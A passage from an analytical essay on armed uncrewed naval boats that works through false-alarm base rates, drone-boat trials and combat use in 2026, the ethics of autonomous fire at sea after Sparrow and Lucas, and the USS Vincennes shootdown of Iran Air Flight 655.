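The prediction's accuracy is limited, though. At 1,000 metres, an error of one degree in the boat's course shifts its predicted path sideways by about 17 metres. The Tharath came within about 23 metres of the ship, so an error of a degree or two would be enough to confuse a close pass with a ramming. The boat could also turn again after the prediction was made.

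A boat's radar track may not show why it is approaching. A fisherman may drive straight at a ship to keep it from cutting through his nets. A skipper whose engine will not stop cannot obey a warning, even if he understands it. A crew that doesn't understand the warning may come closer to find out what the ship wants. All of these boats would leave radar tracks much like an attacker's. A camera helps, since it may show nets on the deck or somebody struggling with an engine, but these cues need interpretation. For example, a wave can be a greeting, a plea to keep off the nets or, as at Aden, an attacker's disguise.

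People cannot reliably tell a fishing boat from an attacker either. The Rappahannock's team fired on one in daylight, though it had no military markings. Recognising the type of boat would not have settled whether it was a threat, because Iran's Revolutionary Guard also uses small, fast craft. The team had too little evidence as well as too little time, and software would have lacked the same evidence. Given a rule to fire when a boat approached fast, did not respond and came within 100 yards, it would also have fired.

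### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose software classifies 10,000 approaching boats, of which 10 are hostile. It flags 99% of the hostile boats and 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.9 hostile boats and 99.9 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the boats it flags are hostile.

The general formula is

share of flagged boats that are hostile = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of approaching boats that are hostile (the base rate), *s* is the share of attackers the software catches and *f* is the share of harmless boats it wrongly flags. With *s* fixed at 99%, the results are:

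| Hostile boats in 10,000 | Harmless boats wrongly flagged | Boats flagged | Share of flagged boats that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | about 110 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1,080 | 92% |
| 10 | 1 in 19,000 | about 10 | 95% |

The same software is wrong about ten in eleven flagged boats in the first row and one in twelve in the second, only because the traffic is different. To be 95% sure that the software is right about a flagged boat in the first kind of traffic, the navy would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 19,000.

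These rates are illustrative, and the first row probably overstates how often the software would be right in peacetime. The Navy's spokesman cited two fatal small-boat attacks on American naval crews in the twelve years before the Rappahannock shooting, one on the Cole and one on the men from the Firebolt. McKnight writes that pleasure craft and fishing boats often approach naval ships. If that happened just ten times a day across the whole fleet, the base rate of attacks was around 1 in 20,000, and about one in 200 boats flagged by the software in the first row would be an attacker.

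Warnings can make it much more likely that a boat still approaching is hostile. If they turn away nine in ten of the harmless boats flagged in the first row, and no attackers, about half of the boats still approaching are hostile. A second round would turn away a smaller share of the remaining harmless boats, because those that missed the first warning disproportionately have no radio, a loud engine or a crew looking the other way, and are likely to miss the next one too. The hostile share would therefore be lower than the 91% that an equally effective second round would produce.

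Somebody who only counts lives could defend firing even when the chance that a boat is an attacker is 9%. Shooting at all 110 boats would stop about ten attacks. If each attack would have killed 17 people, as at Aden, that saves about 170 sailors, and if each mistaken shooting kills one person, as off Dubai, about 100 fishermen die. But the result depends heavily on these assumptions. The Tharath had eight people aboard, and if each mistaken shooting killed two people instead of one, firing would kill more people than it saved. At a base rate of 1 in 20,000, the navy would fire on about 200 harmless boats for each attack it stopped. The calculation also gives the fishermen's deaths no special weight, although they have threatened nobody and have not agreed to run military risks. A 9% chance of an attack is far short of the imminent threat that self-defence requires. If the patrol boat has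 no crew, firing may not save any sailors.

The case for automatic fire is much stronger where nearly every approaching boat is an attacker, as may be the case in a sea battle or a harbour closed to civilian traffic. A navy can also reduce the number of harmless boats that approach its ships. After the shooting, the US Fifth Fleet expanded its escorts for ships heading into port and worked with the Emirati authorities on flyers in five languages telling fishermen to keep clear of naval vessels. When fewer harmless boats come near, each alarm is more likely to be correct, even if the software hasn't improved.

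### The missing error rates

Real figures would be better than illustrative ones, but they are scarce. In 2008 the head of the US Navy asked for a study of how well American forces could respond to threats from small vessels. The Navy classified all of it, and the public version, the National Research Council's *U.S. Naval Forces' Capabilities for Responding to Small Vessel Threats* (2013), contains only the background and the committee's instructions. Researchers do publish accuracy figures for software that recognises types of ship in photographs, but telling a ferry from a trawler is a different task from telling a fisherman from a bomber in the same kind of boat.

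Even without secrecy, the software's error rates would be hard to establish. To show with 95% statistical confidence that its false-alarm rate was below 1 in 19,000, a navy would have to record about 57,000 harmless approaches without one false alarm. A fleet could collect that many over some years. Showing with the same confidence that the software misses fewer than 1% of attackers would take about 300 attacks without a miss, and no peacetime navy has 300 real attacks to test on. It can stage them, but its own sailors would be driving the boats the way they imagine an attacker would.

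Sometimes nobody learns, even afterwards, whether an approaching boat was a threat. When skiffs closed on another Navy tanker, USNS Lenthall, its security team drove them off. In *US Navy security team warns would be attackers*, U.S. Africa Command praised the team but conceded that it was unclear whether the people in the skiffs had meant to attack. Such an encounter cannot be scored as a success or a false alarm, so it cannot be used to train software to tell attackers from harmless boats.

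The error rate of human crews is just as poorly known, so nobody can show that software makes fewer mistakes than people do when firing on small boats. This weakens the argument for letting it fire on those grounds. But a gunner's mistake is easier to excuse than one made by software. The gunner on the Rappahannock had seconds to decide and was afraid for his ship, and the Navy judged his mistake by what a reasonable person would have believed in his place. Whoever sets the firing rule for a drone boat has months to decide and is in no danger. If they calculate beforehand that ten of every eleven flagged boats will be harmless, they cannot later call the death of a fisherman a reasonable mistake.

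## Armed boats with no crew

Several navies now have drone boats that could run such a firing rule. By December 2026, navies had used these boats to patrol, ram ships, shoot down drones, fire on other boats and rescue people. Software does much of the steering and some of the searching. No navy or manufacturer appears to have described a drone boat firing on a crewed vessel without a person's approval, though several have not said who approved the shot.

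### What BAE Systems tested

*BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a trial. BAE Systems, a British arms company, fitted its Nautomate control system to a 14-metre Omani patrol boat that can reach 60 knots. Its builder had not designed the boat to run by itself.

In one scenario, the boat patrolled an area and, without human help, identified and chased a vessel that was playing the part of a threat. In another, it carried a remotely operated gun. A human operator identified the target as a threat and authorised an attack on that target only. The system then aimed and fired from about 1 km away.

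BAE says the system scored direct hits at 1 km, while a former Royal Marine working the gun by hand had to get within about 500 metres for comparable results. It also says the system needed less ammunition and stayed accurate at speed in rough water. But BAE is selling the product and mentions only one gunner, and Bahtic's account gives no hit rates. The claim is still plausible, because a computer can correct for a boat's roll faster than a person can.

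A system can aim accurately at a target that its operator has misidentified. If the operator had mistakenly selected a fishing boat, the system would have hit it from twice as far away.

But better aim gives the operator more time. The explosive craft approaches at 40 knots, and the drone boat must stop it before it comes within 200 metres. A gunner who hits reliably only within 500 metres has about 15 seconds to do that, while a gun that hits at 1 km has 39. An operator could spend the extra 24 seconds studying the camera picture and ordering a warning shot, and the gun would still have 15 seconds to stop the craft. The trial is good evidence for letting software aim, but if anything it weakens the case for letting software decide to fire.

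The patrol scenario did test identification, but apparently in an easy form. The testers supplied the threat, and Bahtic mentions no civilian traffic that the software had to distinguish from it. BAE also did not report combining the two scenarios to have the boat find, chase and fire on a target by itself. BAE chose to keep a person in the loop, but combining the scenarios would probably take little extra engineering, since the same system steers the boat and aims the gun.

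The company made the same choice with an older armed boat. The Engineer's *BAE Systems demonstrates unmanned armed boat* describes an inflatable that could reach 45 knots and navigate by itself while a human operator kept control of the weapon.

BAE's advertising is less clear than its trials about whether a person must approve firing. BAE Systems' *Nautomate®* product page offers a "fully autonomous military control system", and a press release on Zawya, *BAE Systems and UES sign agreement to offer Nautomate autonomous control system*, promises every level of autonomy from remote control upwards. Both phrases could describe a boat that steers itself everywhere and never fires without approval, but a buyer might also take them to mean that the boat can fire on its own.

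### Drone boats at war

On 12 September 2026 the Ukrainian Navy announced that one of its drone boats, a Sargan-3000, had sunk a Russian one in the Black Sea. It was the first known fight between two such boats. *World's First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success* (Sutton, 2026) identifies the Russian boat as an improved Zafir, a small, fast craft that probably carried an explosive charge for ramming. The Sargan used a 12.7 mm machine gun, which has the same calibre as the gun that killed the fisherman off Dubai.

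Reports of the fight differ on how much the boat did by itself. NV's *Ukraine’s Sargan destroys Russian drone boat in first-ever naval drone battle* (2026) calls the gun turret "automated", while Sutton calls it a remote weapon station, which usually means someone elsewhere aims it through a camera. In NV's version, military intelligence found the target, but in *The first USV duel* (2026), the Sargan detected it. A Ukrainian news report in Russian, 24 Канал's *Украинский дрон одержал победу* (2026), concludes that nothing in the Navy's announcement supports the idea that the boat decided to fire by itself. That seems right, though the announcement doesn't rule out that possibility.

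If the software did fire by itself, it destroyed a machine. Autonomous fire between boats is easiest to justify in this case, provided somebody has established that the other boat is empty.

According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Navy just showed the Barracuda sea drone leading a three-drone strike* (2026), another Ukrainian boat shot down a Shahed, a Russian explosive drone, in April with an interceptor launched from its deck. In May, Ukraine showed a boat carrying 27 AI-guided interceptors, and in July another boat put an armed ground robot ashore on a Russian-held spit. The interceptors are aimed at other machines, but people were within range when a machine gun on a floating platform fired towards a drilling rig that Russian special forces were using. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine unleashes machine gun-toting drones into the Black Sea* (2026) quotes a military blogger who thought the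 platform was probably Sargan. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Naval Drone Carrier Intercepts Shahed UAV Using Air-to-Air Drone System* (2026) describes a machine gun on another boat as "likely for self-defense", although the boat has no crew to protect.

The United States used drone boats later, in its war with Iran. In NDTV's *US Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats In Conflict With Iran*, the Pentagon confirmed that drone speedboats were on patrol. Then, on 12 July, three Corsair drone boats struck the naval base at Bandar Abbas. In its official statement, *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026), CENTCOM does not say who or what controlled them. Altman (2026), in *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time*, thinks the video shows one of them hitting a midget submarine on the dock. Boats used this way are closer to missiles than to patrol boats,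 because somebody had presumably chosen the base as the target before they set off, even if software steered them through the harbour.

In October the US Navy sent a drone boat to sea with an aircraft carrier's escort group for the first time. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that the Navy has not disclosed the type of boat or what it carries. But the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, said, "Imagine having more guns out there".

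Claims that the boats can act alone under jamming are vaguer still. Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026) says the Corsair's AI reportedly helps it navigate and operate without communications or satellite navigation. "Operate" could mean returning home or continuing an attack. BAE Systems' brochure *Nautomate® Intelligent autonomous control system* lists a "lost-communication protocol" as a safety feature, alongside an operator emergency stop and keep-out zones. That name could describe a protocol that stops the boat's engine or one that continues its mission.

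### A vessel or a weapon?

*When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas, 2016) examines the ethics of armed autonomous boats and submarines, and was written before navies had much experience with them. Robert Sparrow is a philosopher who helped found ICRAC, a group that wants a person to control every attack, and George Lucas taught at the US Naval Academy. They take opposite sides on autonomous weapons in general, but tried to set that dispute aside and focus on ethical questions specific to the sea.

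War at sea is peculiar partly because the sea itself kills people, so seafarers have long accepted a duty to rescue one another, including enemies. People aboard a ship also sink with it, so the rules of naval war deal mostly with vessels and much less with individuals. Nobody owns the high seas, and neutral trade continues across them during wars.

Much then depends on whether an armed autonomous boat is a vessel or a weapon. When Sparrow and Lucas wrote, lawyers tended to treat larger autonomous boats as vessels in their own right, and remotely steered ones as extensions of the ship that controlled them. A vessel may sail the high seas freely, but it has to keep a look-out, tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and help people in the water. A weapon has none of these obligations, but the officer who launches it has to make sure its use is lawful.

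Whether an autonomous boat counts as a weapon or a warship matters when an enemy surrenders. If an enemy ship surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it, the sinking is a tragedy but not a crime, whereas it is a war crime for a warship to open fire on an enemy that has clearly surrendered. A navy that classed its autonomous boat as a weapon could claim the same excuse as the submarine's crew, even if the boat fired hours after anyone had last looked at the target. Sparrow and Lucas doubt that this excuse would hold if the delay were days.

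Classing the boat as a weapon, though, may bring it under the law on mines. International law bans drifting mines that do not disarm themselves within an hour, because they endanger shipping, and Sparrow and Lucas think armed autonomous submarines, at least, could well be considered a sophisticated kind of drifting mine. A navy cannot fairly claim a vessel's freedom of navigation for its boat while excusing whatever the boat hits as if it were a torpedo. It seems right to judge a boat that patrols for weeks, changes course and chooses among targets as a vessel, because it behaves much more like one. Under either classification, the duties fall on people, since a boat cannot have duties.

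### Which ships it may attack

Sparrow and Lucas expect software to tell targets apart more easily at sea than on land. There are fewer objects to confuse, and radar and sonar separate warships from merchant ships fairly well. This holds for large ships on the open ocean, but much less for speedboats ten miles off Dubai. Even with large ships, Sparrow and Lucas find four cases that would give software trouble.

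Neutral warships can be hard to tell from enemy ones because different navies sail similar ships. The software may have to work out whose ship it has found from where the ship has been and how it is behaving. A navy could instead let the boat attack only targets that are firing. Sparrow and Lucas object that this would make the boat far less useful for strikes or for closing off an area. The limit would be less of a handicap on a defensive patrol, and it would have spared the fishermen on the Tharath. But it would also prevent the boat from stopping one full of explosives, which attacks without firing.

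The software must also recognise surrender, which crews signal with flags, lights and a change in how the ship behaves. Sparrow and Lucas imagine that warships might one day carry a surrender beacon that machines can read. A speedboat would have no beacon, so its crew would probably put their hands up, which may look on camera much like the bombers' wave at Aden.

Sparrow and Lucas hold that attacking a ship too badly damaged to fight or signal is morally wrong, even if the law allows it. People can sometimes tell when a ship is helpless because they know how ships and frightened crews behave. The Phalanx on USS El Paso operated without such knowledge and kept shooting at a target drone that was already falling.

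Merchant ships may be the hardest to judge. A merchant ship can become a lawful target by carrying enemy troops, who may not be visible from outside, and a boat without a crew can't board it to look. Between April and June 2026, US forces blockading Iranian ports redirected more than 140 ships, disabled nine that did not comply and let through over 50 that were supporting humanitarian aid, according to figures in Altman. A drone boat could have followed and hailed those ships, but it could not have opened their holds to check whether the cargo was food.

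Sparrow and Lucas disagree openly about proportionality. Sparrow argues that weighing deaths against military gain requires an understanding of the world that software will lack for the foreseeable future. Lucas expects software to do this better than people, given how limited people's judgement is. Both agree that the weighing is harder than it appears from the law. In their view, enemy sailors' lives count morally, along with civilians' lives, and so does harm to marine life, which is difficult to predict because wind and tides spread it.

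Lucas and Sparrow also may not agree on whether it is enough for a weapon to make no more mistakes than a person. The paper cites Lucas's earlier work for the view that the rules of war exist to protect civilians, so a weapon that spares more civilians satisfies them better. It cites Sparrow's for the opposite view, that the rules are demands on the person who decides to kill. An autonomous weapon can't meet those demands, because nobody is deciding at the moment of the attack. Ten years of progress in AI have made Sparrow's forecast about software's understanding look weaker, but his claim that a person must decide would stand even if the software never made a mistake.

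### Fear among civilian ships

Sparrow and Lucas argue that autonomous weapons could undermine freedom of navigation even if the chance of an accidental attack were tiny, because merchant crews might refuse to enter waters where the weapons were known to operate. Freedom of navigation exists so that ships will carry trade, and it fails in that purpose if they stay in port. They add that the crews' fear may reflect a moral belief rather than merely a miscalculation. A captain who accepts the risk of being hit by a human gunner's mistake but refuses the same risk from a machine may believe that only people should decide to kill.

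Sparrow and Lucas test the idea against CAPTOR, a moored American mine that detects enemy submarines by sound and launches a torpedo at them without human approval. The US Navy has had versions since 1979, without much international outcry. Sparrow and Lucas caution against relying on this example because the mine stays in one place, threatens only submarines, and had killed no civilians when they wrote. They still expect states to eventually accept armed autonomous boats, as happened with submarines.

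The fighting in 2026 does not settle whether fear of armed boats with no crew justifies banning them. The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine wins first reported naval drone‑on‑drone battle in the Black Sea* reports that Ukrainian drone boats hit more than 100 Russian vessels over the summer. Russian crews have good reason to fear these boats, but mainly because Ukraine means to hit their ships. Fear alone seems a weak reason for a ban, since people can get used to a danger that turns out to be small. It is a better reason for a navy to have a person approve each shot and to tell other ships that it does.

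### The duty of rescue

The duty of rescue applies only when a vessel can help without endangering itself and those aboard. Sparrow and Lucas note that removing the crew could either widen this duty or remove it. With nobody aboard to be harmed, an uncrewed boat may have to attempt rescues that a crewed ship could refuse, perhaps even during a battle. But a boat that can't rescue anyone has no duty to try, and nobody expects a cruise missile to pick up survivors. A navy could therefore escape the duty by buying boats that can't perform rescues.

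They think it unlikely that an autonomous vessel could take prisoners aboard, but suggest that larger armed boats should at least carry life rafts to drop and beacons to call other ships. They also raise the possibility that deploying these boats without any such equipment is wrong.

The duty looks more practical now than it did in 2016. Altman reports that in June 2026 a Corsair, which is only 24 feet long, picked up the crew of an American helicopter that had gone down in the Gulf of Oman, in the first known rescue by a drone boat. The airmen may have been fit enough to climb aboard, which a wounded fisherman might not be, and somebody may have steered the boat to them. Even so, a navy that sends this kind of boat to rescue its own aircrew will find it hard to argue that the same boat cannot help people it has shot by mistake.

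### Asking a person when in doubt

Sparrow and Lucas consider a compromise in which the boat attacks clear targets by itself and refers doubtful ones to a human supervisor. Their first objection is that this assumes the software can estimate its own risk of error more easily than it can identify the target. That assumption may be false. Referral can catch a mistake only when the software rates the case as doubtful, so if it classifies a fishing boat as an attacker with high confidence, the armed boat will attack without referring the decision to the supervisor.

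The compromise also needs a working radio link. An enemy can jam the link or attack the relay stations, and a submarine that transmits may give away its position. Sparrow and Lucas conclude that supervision might work against weak opponents but is unlikely to appeal to navies that expect to fight strong ones. This prediction may well prove right, but it does not show that a navy is entitled to drop the supervisor.

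### With nobody aboard to save

People in danger are given some allowance for acting hastily, as the gunner on the Rappahannock was. An unmanned boat has no crew to protect, so it doesn't have that reason to hurry. It can wait for a better look, turn away or, at worst, hold its fire and be sunk.

Sparrow and Lucas argue that whether a precaution is feasible depends partly on the danger to whoever takes it. A navy can't ask a sailor to approach a suspected bomb with a searchlight, but it can send an empty boat and make the boat wait for a supervisor's permission before attacking. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning would make every fully autonomous attack by a drone boat unethical.

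A simple calculation shows how much the crew matters. Let *p* be the chance that an approaching craft is hostile. Suppose that holding fire against a real attacker would kill 20 sailors, and that firing on a harmless boat would kill 4 fishermen. Holding fire then costs 20*p* lives on average, and firing costs 4(1 − *p*). Firing costs fewer lives when

20*p* > 4(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 4/24, or about 17%.

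At exactly that chance, one boat in six is an attacker, so shooting at all six saves 20 sailors and kills 20 fishermen in the other five. The 9% chance calculated earlier for a flagged boat in ordinary traffic would be below that threshold.

More generally, the threshold is *F*/(*S* + *F*), where *F* is the number of people that firing kills if the craft is harmless and *S* is the number it saves if the craft is hostile. If the boat has no crew and is protecting nobody behind it, *S* is zero and the threshold is 100%. Even when the attack is certain to be real, firing is no better than holding fire, because it saves no lives.

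| What the gun protects | Lives saved if the craft is hostile | Lives lost if it is harmless | Chance of hostility above which firing saves lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crew of 20 | 20 | 4 | 17% |
| A ship with 20 aboard that can stop three attacks in four by itself | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| An empty boat whose captured weapons might kill someone later | 0.2 | 4 | 95% |
| An empty boat | 0 | 4 | None |

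The figures leave out the attackers' lives. Accounts of self-defence usually do the same, but in those the defender is saving somebody. The omission is harder to accept when the defender is saving equipment, since most people think it wrong to kill a thief to keep a car. The equipment is also cheap by naval standards. Inside Unmanned Systems puts the likely cost of a Corsair at $1 million to $1.2 million, and the US Navy deliberately blew up three in one night.

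The argument has limited scope in war, because an attack on an identified enemy warship doesn't have to be justified as self-defence. But the argument does remove the excuse for shooting before anyone knows what the target is.

### The people the boat is guarding

An obvious reply is that drone boats guard things. In August 2026 the Romanian coast guard found a drone boat loaded with explosives a few hundred metres from a Black Sea gas platform where several hundred people were working. According to Ars Technica's *Fighter jets help destroy Russian drone boat near European offshore gas platform* (2026), a Romanian fighter disabled it with cannon fire so that bomb-disposal experts could blow it up. If a drone boat had been guarding that platform, the workers' lives would still have been at stake, even though the guard had no crew. Sparrow and Lucas make a similar reply about friendly forces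 who depend on an unmanned vessel and may die if they lose it.

The reply is correct that the lives belong in the calculation, but they count only to the extent that the drone boat's shot would save them. If the guarded ship's own guns would stop three attacks in four, the shot saves an average of 5 of the 20 sailors, and the threshold rises from 17% to 44%. The people under protection are also close by, so someone on the supply ship or the platform can watch the camera picture and approve the shot over a short radio link, which is much harder to jam than a long one. Because that person is also in danger, they have a better claim than a programmer to the allowance made for hasty decisions.

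### Weapons worth capturing

An enemy may want what a drone boat carries. Some Sargans carry anti-aircraft missiles, Sutton writes, and any military boat has software and radios worth studying. Altman links to reports that Iran tried to steal one US Navy drone boat and captured a submersible drone. An enemy could use a captured missile to kill people who would have lived if the boat had defended itself.

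The risk from any one encounter is small. Suppose that each capture brought a 1% chance of a later attack that kills 20 people. Firing would then save 0.2 lives on average, and would be justified only if the craft were at least 95% likely to be hostile. Capture also takes minutes, because somebody has to come alongside, get aboard and attach a tow rope. The operator can watch all of this, and meanwhile the boat can erase its software, lock its gun or flood its hull. It should not blow itself up with people aboard, because that would amount to firing at them.

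### Rights and sums

Many philosophers would object to the calculation itself, because they think a navy wrongs harmless fishermen if it kills them to make other people safer, however many people that saves. With 300 workers at risk on the gas platform and 4 fishermen per boat, for example, the threshold falls to 4/304, or 1.3%. A navy at that threshold would fire on 75 harmless boats, with 300 fishermen in them, for every attacker it stopped, and hardly anyone would call this defence.

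The objection is good, but it doesn't strengthen the case for letting an empty boat fire. It means a crewed ship should require much more than a 17% chance before firing, since at 17% most of the crews it shoots would be innocent. The threshold for an empty boat is already as high as it can go. The calculation is most useful as a lower limit, because where firing would not even save lives on average, there is no need to argue about whose rights come first.

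Somebody could reply that states also have a right to send boats to sea without having them rammed, so it is unreasonable to demand checks that usually get the boat destroyed. Sparrow and Lucas note that risk to the vessel may count in judging which precautions are feasible. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons fits this view, since it makes an exception for defending unmanned vessels. The reply has some force in wartime, because a navy that loses every boat that stops to check will soon run out of boats. It supports a limit on how long a boat must wait when facing a probable enemy. But a boat's military value cannot justify shooting at something that is more likely to be a trawler, because proportionality allows some harm to bystanders near a military target, not attacks aimed at the bystanders themselves.

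### When the radio link fails

An enemy can jam the communications of any boat that needs permission to fire, leaving it unable to shoot. According to the lost-link argument, the boat must therefore be free to fire on its own once contact is lost. Whether that follows depends on what would be lost if the boat held its fire. If it has no crew and is protecting nothing, only the boat would be lost.

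A failed link is some evidence of an attack. Suppose attackers jam the link in half of their attacks, and it fails for other reasons in one in twenty harmless encounters. A failed link then multiplies the odds of an attack by ten, which would raise a flagged boat's chance of being hostile from 9% to about 50%. If 20 sailors depended on the drone boat, that increase could matter a great deal. If nobody did, a navy that fired would kill a crew of fishermen about half the time to save an unmanned boat.

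An enemy can exploit either rule. If the boat holds its fire when it loses contact, the enemy can jam it and then sink it, and the navy loses equipment. If the boat fires by itself, the enemy can jam it near a fishing fleet and let the navy take the blame for any civilians it kills.

A navy can do plenty before accepting either. Russian drone boats attack together with flying drones that can relay their radio signals, according to Sutton, so a navy worried about its link can buy relays. An operator can also approve a particular target while the link still works. In BAE's trial the approval covered one designated target, and a boat could attack such a target after losing contact, much as a homing missile does. The approval should expire quickly, perhaps within a minute, because the target may surrender or turn out to be towing nets.

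A boat that loses contact ought to default to harmless behaviour, which also protects its own side. In August 1944 the US Navy prepared 54 radio-controlled boats full of explosives for the landings in southern France. Inside Unmanned Systems recounts that most of the boats off one beach malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy some that were veering towards friendly ships.

The last case is a boat that a navy sends to hunt far from help, in waters where the enemy jams communications. The argument for autonomy here is that the navy could not use the boat for this work without it, which is no longer an argument about self-defence. That could be a serious reason in a war between fleets, where the targets are large warships that radar can identify, a long way from any fishing ground. It is a poor reason off a busy coast, because a weapon can be useful and still be unacceptable, as drifting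 mines are.

Shephard asks what happens to drone boats if the ship that controls them is lost. A navy would want to program their response beforehand. If the ship has sunk, the boats can no longer protect it, but its crew may be in the water, and the boats may be the nearest vessels to them. A navy might still be tempted to let the boats fight on.

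## USS Vincennes: a fatal mistake by people in a hurry

Some advocates of autonomous weapons base their case more on human error than on speed or lost radio links. They think machines would kill fewer innocent people, because people who believe they are under attack make terrible mistakes. One of their examples is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. All 290 people aboard died, including 65 children and infants, according to Iran's pleading to the International Court of Justice. The ship's Aegis combat system can detect a target and launch a missile at it by itself, but that morning people identified the target and the captain turned the firing key.

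### Seven minutes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the morning from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. At 06:43 GMT, mid-morning in the Gulf, the Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on Iranian gunboats, some of which had shot at the cruiser's helicopter. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route would take it almost directly over the ship.

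| Time (GMT) | What the ship's data showed | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian code | An operator labels it unknown, assumed enemy |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, climbing through 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter. One of the ship's two main guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers tells his superiors he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge him |
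| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire |
| Just before 06:54 | 12 to 15 miles, about 12,000 feet | An operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship launches two missiles |
| 21 seconds later | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. To keep the working gun pointed at them, the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the control room.

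Iran's pleading also includes the pilot's radio log. At 06:54:00 the pilot told Bandar Abbas that he was leaving 12,000 feet. He signed off eleven seconds later with "thank you, good day", when Rogers had already given the order to fire.

### The code, the silence and the altitude

Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Any aircraft may send a Mode III code, but only military ones send Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code from take-off until the missile hit, and the ship's main system recorded nothing else. But the identification supervisor was also using a separate device that queried one area at a time, and he had to move that area by hand. He set it over the airport as the plane took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The device picked up a Mode II code matching one that Iranian F-14s used. Fogarty thinks the code came from a military aircraft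 on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

The supervisor did check the airline timetable. McCarthy (1991), in *U.S.S. Vincennes (CG 49) Shootdown of Iran Air Flight #655*, calls it a "popular myth" that the timetable could have identified the plane, because the flight was late. Iran argued in its pleading that the timetable could have identified it, since the ship knew that Flight 655 was due and had not yet passed. Iran's argument seems stronger, because if a scheduled flight hasn't appeared, an aircraft that leaves the same airport half an hour late and follows the same route is quite likely to be that flight.

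The warnings were not much use either. UPI (1988) reports that, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, American ships sent seven warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive and four on the civilian emergency frequency, which its crew was supposed to monitor. Fogarty thinks the pilot probably wasn't listening to the emergency frequency, because he was busy climbing and talking to two sets of controllers. Even if he was listening, he may not have realised that "unidentified aircraft" meant him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*, ICAO found that only one warning was specific to Flight 655, and it came from another frigate, USS Sides, about 40 seconds before the attack. As with the fishermen off Dubai, the lack of a reply was very weak evidence of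 hostility.

The strangest error was about altitude. Several crew members believed the aircraft was diving at them, but the tapes show it climbing continuously. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed on the reports of a descent without looking at his own screen, which would have shown the climb. Rogers was watching the large displays, which did not show altitude. Afterwards, several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, when the plane was falling into the sea.

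The Pentagon's first account repeated the crew's mistakes. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been diving, flying at more than 500 mph, and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pairs each claim with the finding that contradicted it.

### Fitting the evidence to an attack

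Because the testimony differed sharply from the tapes, the Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to Bahrain. They attributed the discrepancy to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a particular event may unconsciously distort new information until it fits. The crew had many reasons to expect an attack. The Stark had been attacked only a year earlier, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had predicted trouble around the Fourth of July, and the ship was already in a gunfight. When the supervisor reported a military code, one operator became convinced that an F-14 was attacking. He announced its approach at every gap in the conversation, and was reportedly yelling by the end. The air-defence officer said he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him.

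Fogarty also offers a more mundane explanation. The operator's screen listed both distance and altitude, and the distance was falling, from 15 miles to 9. He may have confused the two, or read out distances that his colleagues took for thousands of feet. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* criticizes Fogarty for giving no opinion on whether the operators were telling the truth. Nobody can now settle which explanation is right, but the answer matters for the argument about machines because software would hardly ever confuse two columns of figures. The influence of expectation is harder to remove, since software also needs some estimate of how likely an attack is before it can interpret a signal.

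The crew had good reason to think that an aircraft they challenged was military. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners. But the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February. Judging by the month before the shooting, an Iranian military plane near an American ship was very unlikely to attack it.

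Commander David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, reasoned much like this. His ship was 18 miles away and received almost the same data over a link. He accepted that the aircraft was an F-14 but judged that it was no threat, because it was climbing, slow and not using its radar, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. He had an easier task than Rogers, since the plane would pass clear of the Sides and he was not in a gunfight. He also assumed that the Vincennes knew something he didn't, and said nothing. According to Fogarty's timeline, two of Carlson's crew recognised the aircraft as a pilgrim flight about three minutes before the launch, but the officer they told did not remember hearing it. (The U.S. Naval Institute places the recognition at almost the moment of launch.)

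The U.S. Naval Institute also blames Rogers for much of the hurry. He raced north for half an hour, crossed into Iranian waters, and got permission to fire on the gunboats before they had turned towards him. If this is right, he helped create the emergency that later excused him, and a faster weapon would not have corrected that.

### Arkin's case for machines

In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the best-known argument that machines could do better. He claims only that machines could behave better than soldiers actually do in war.

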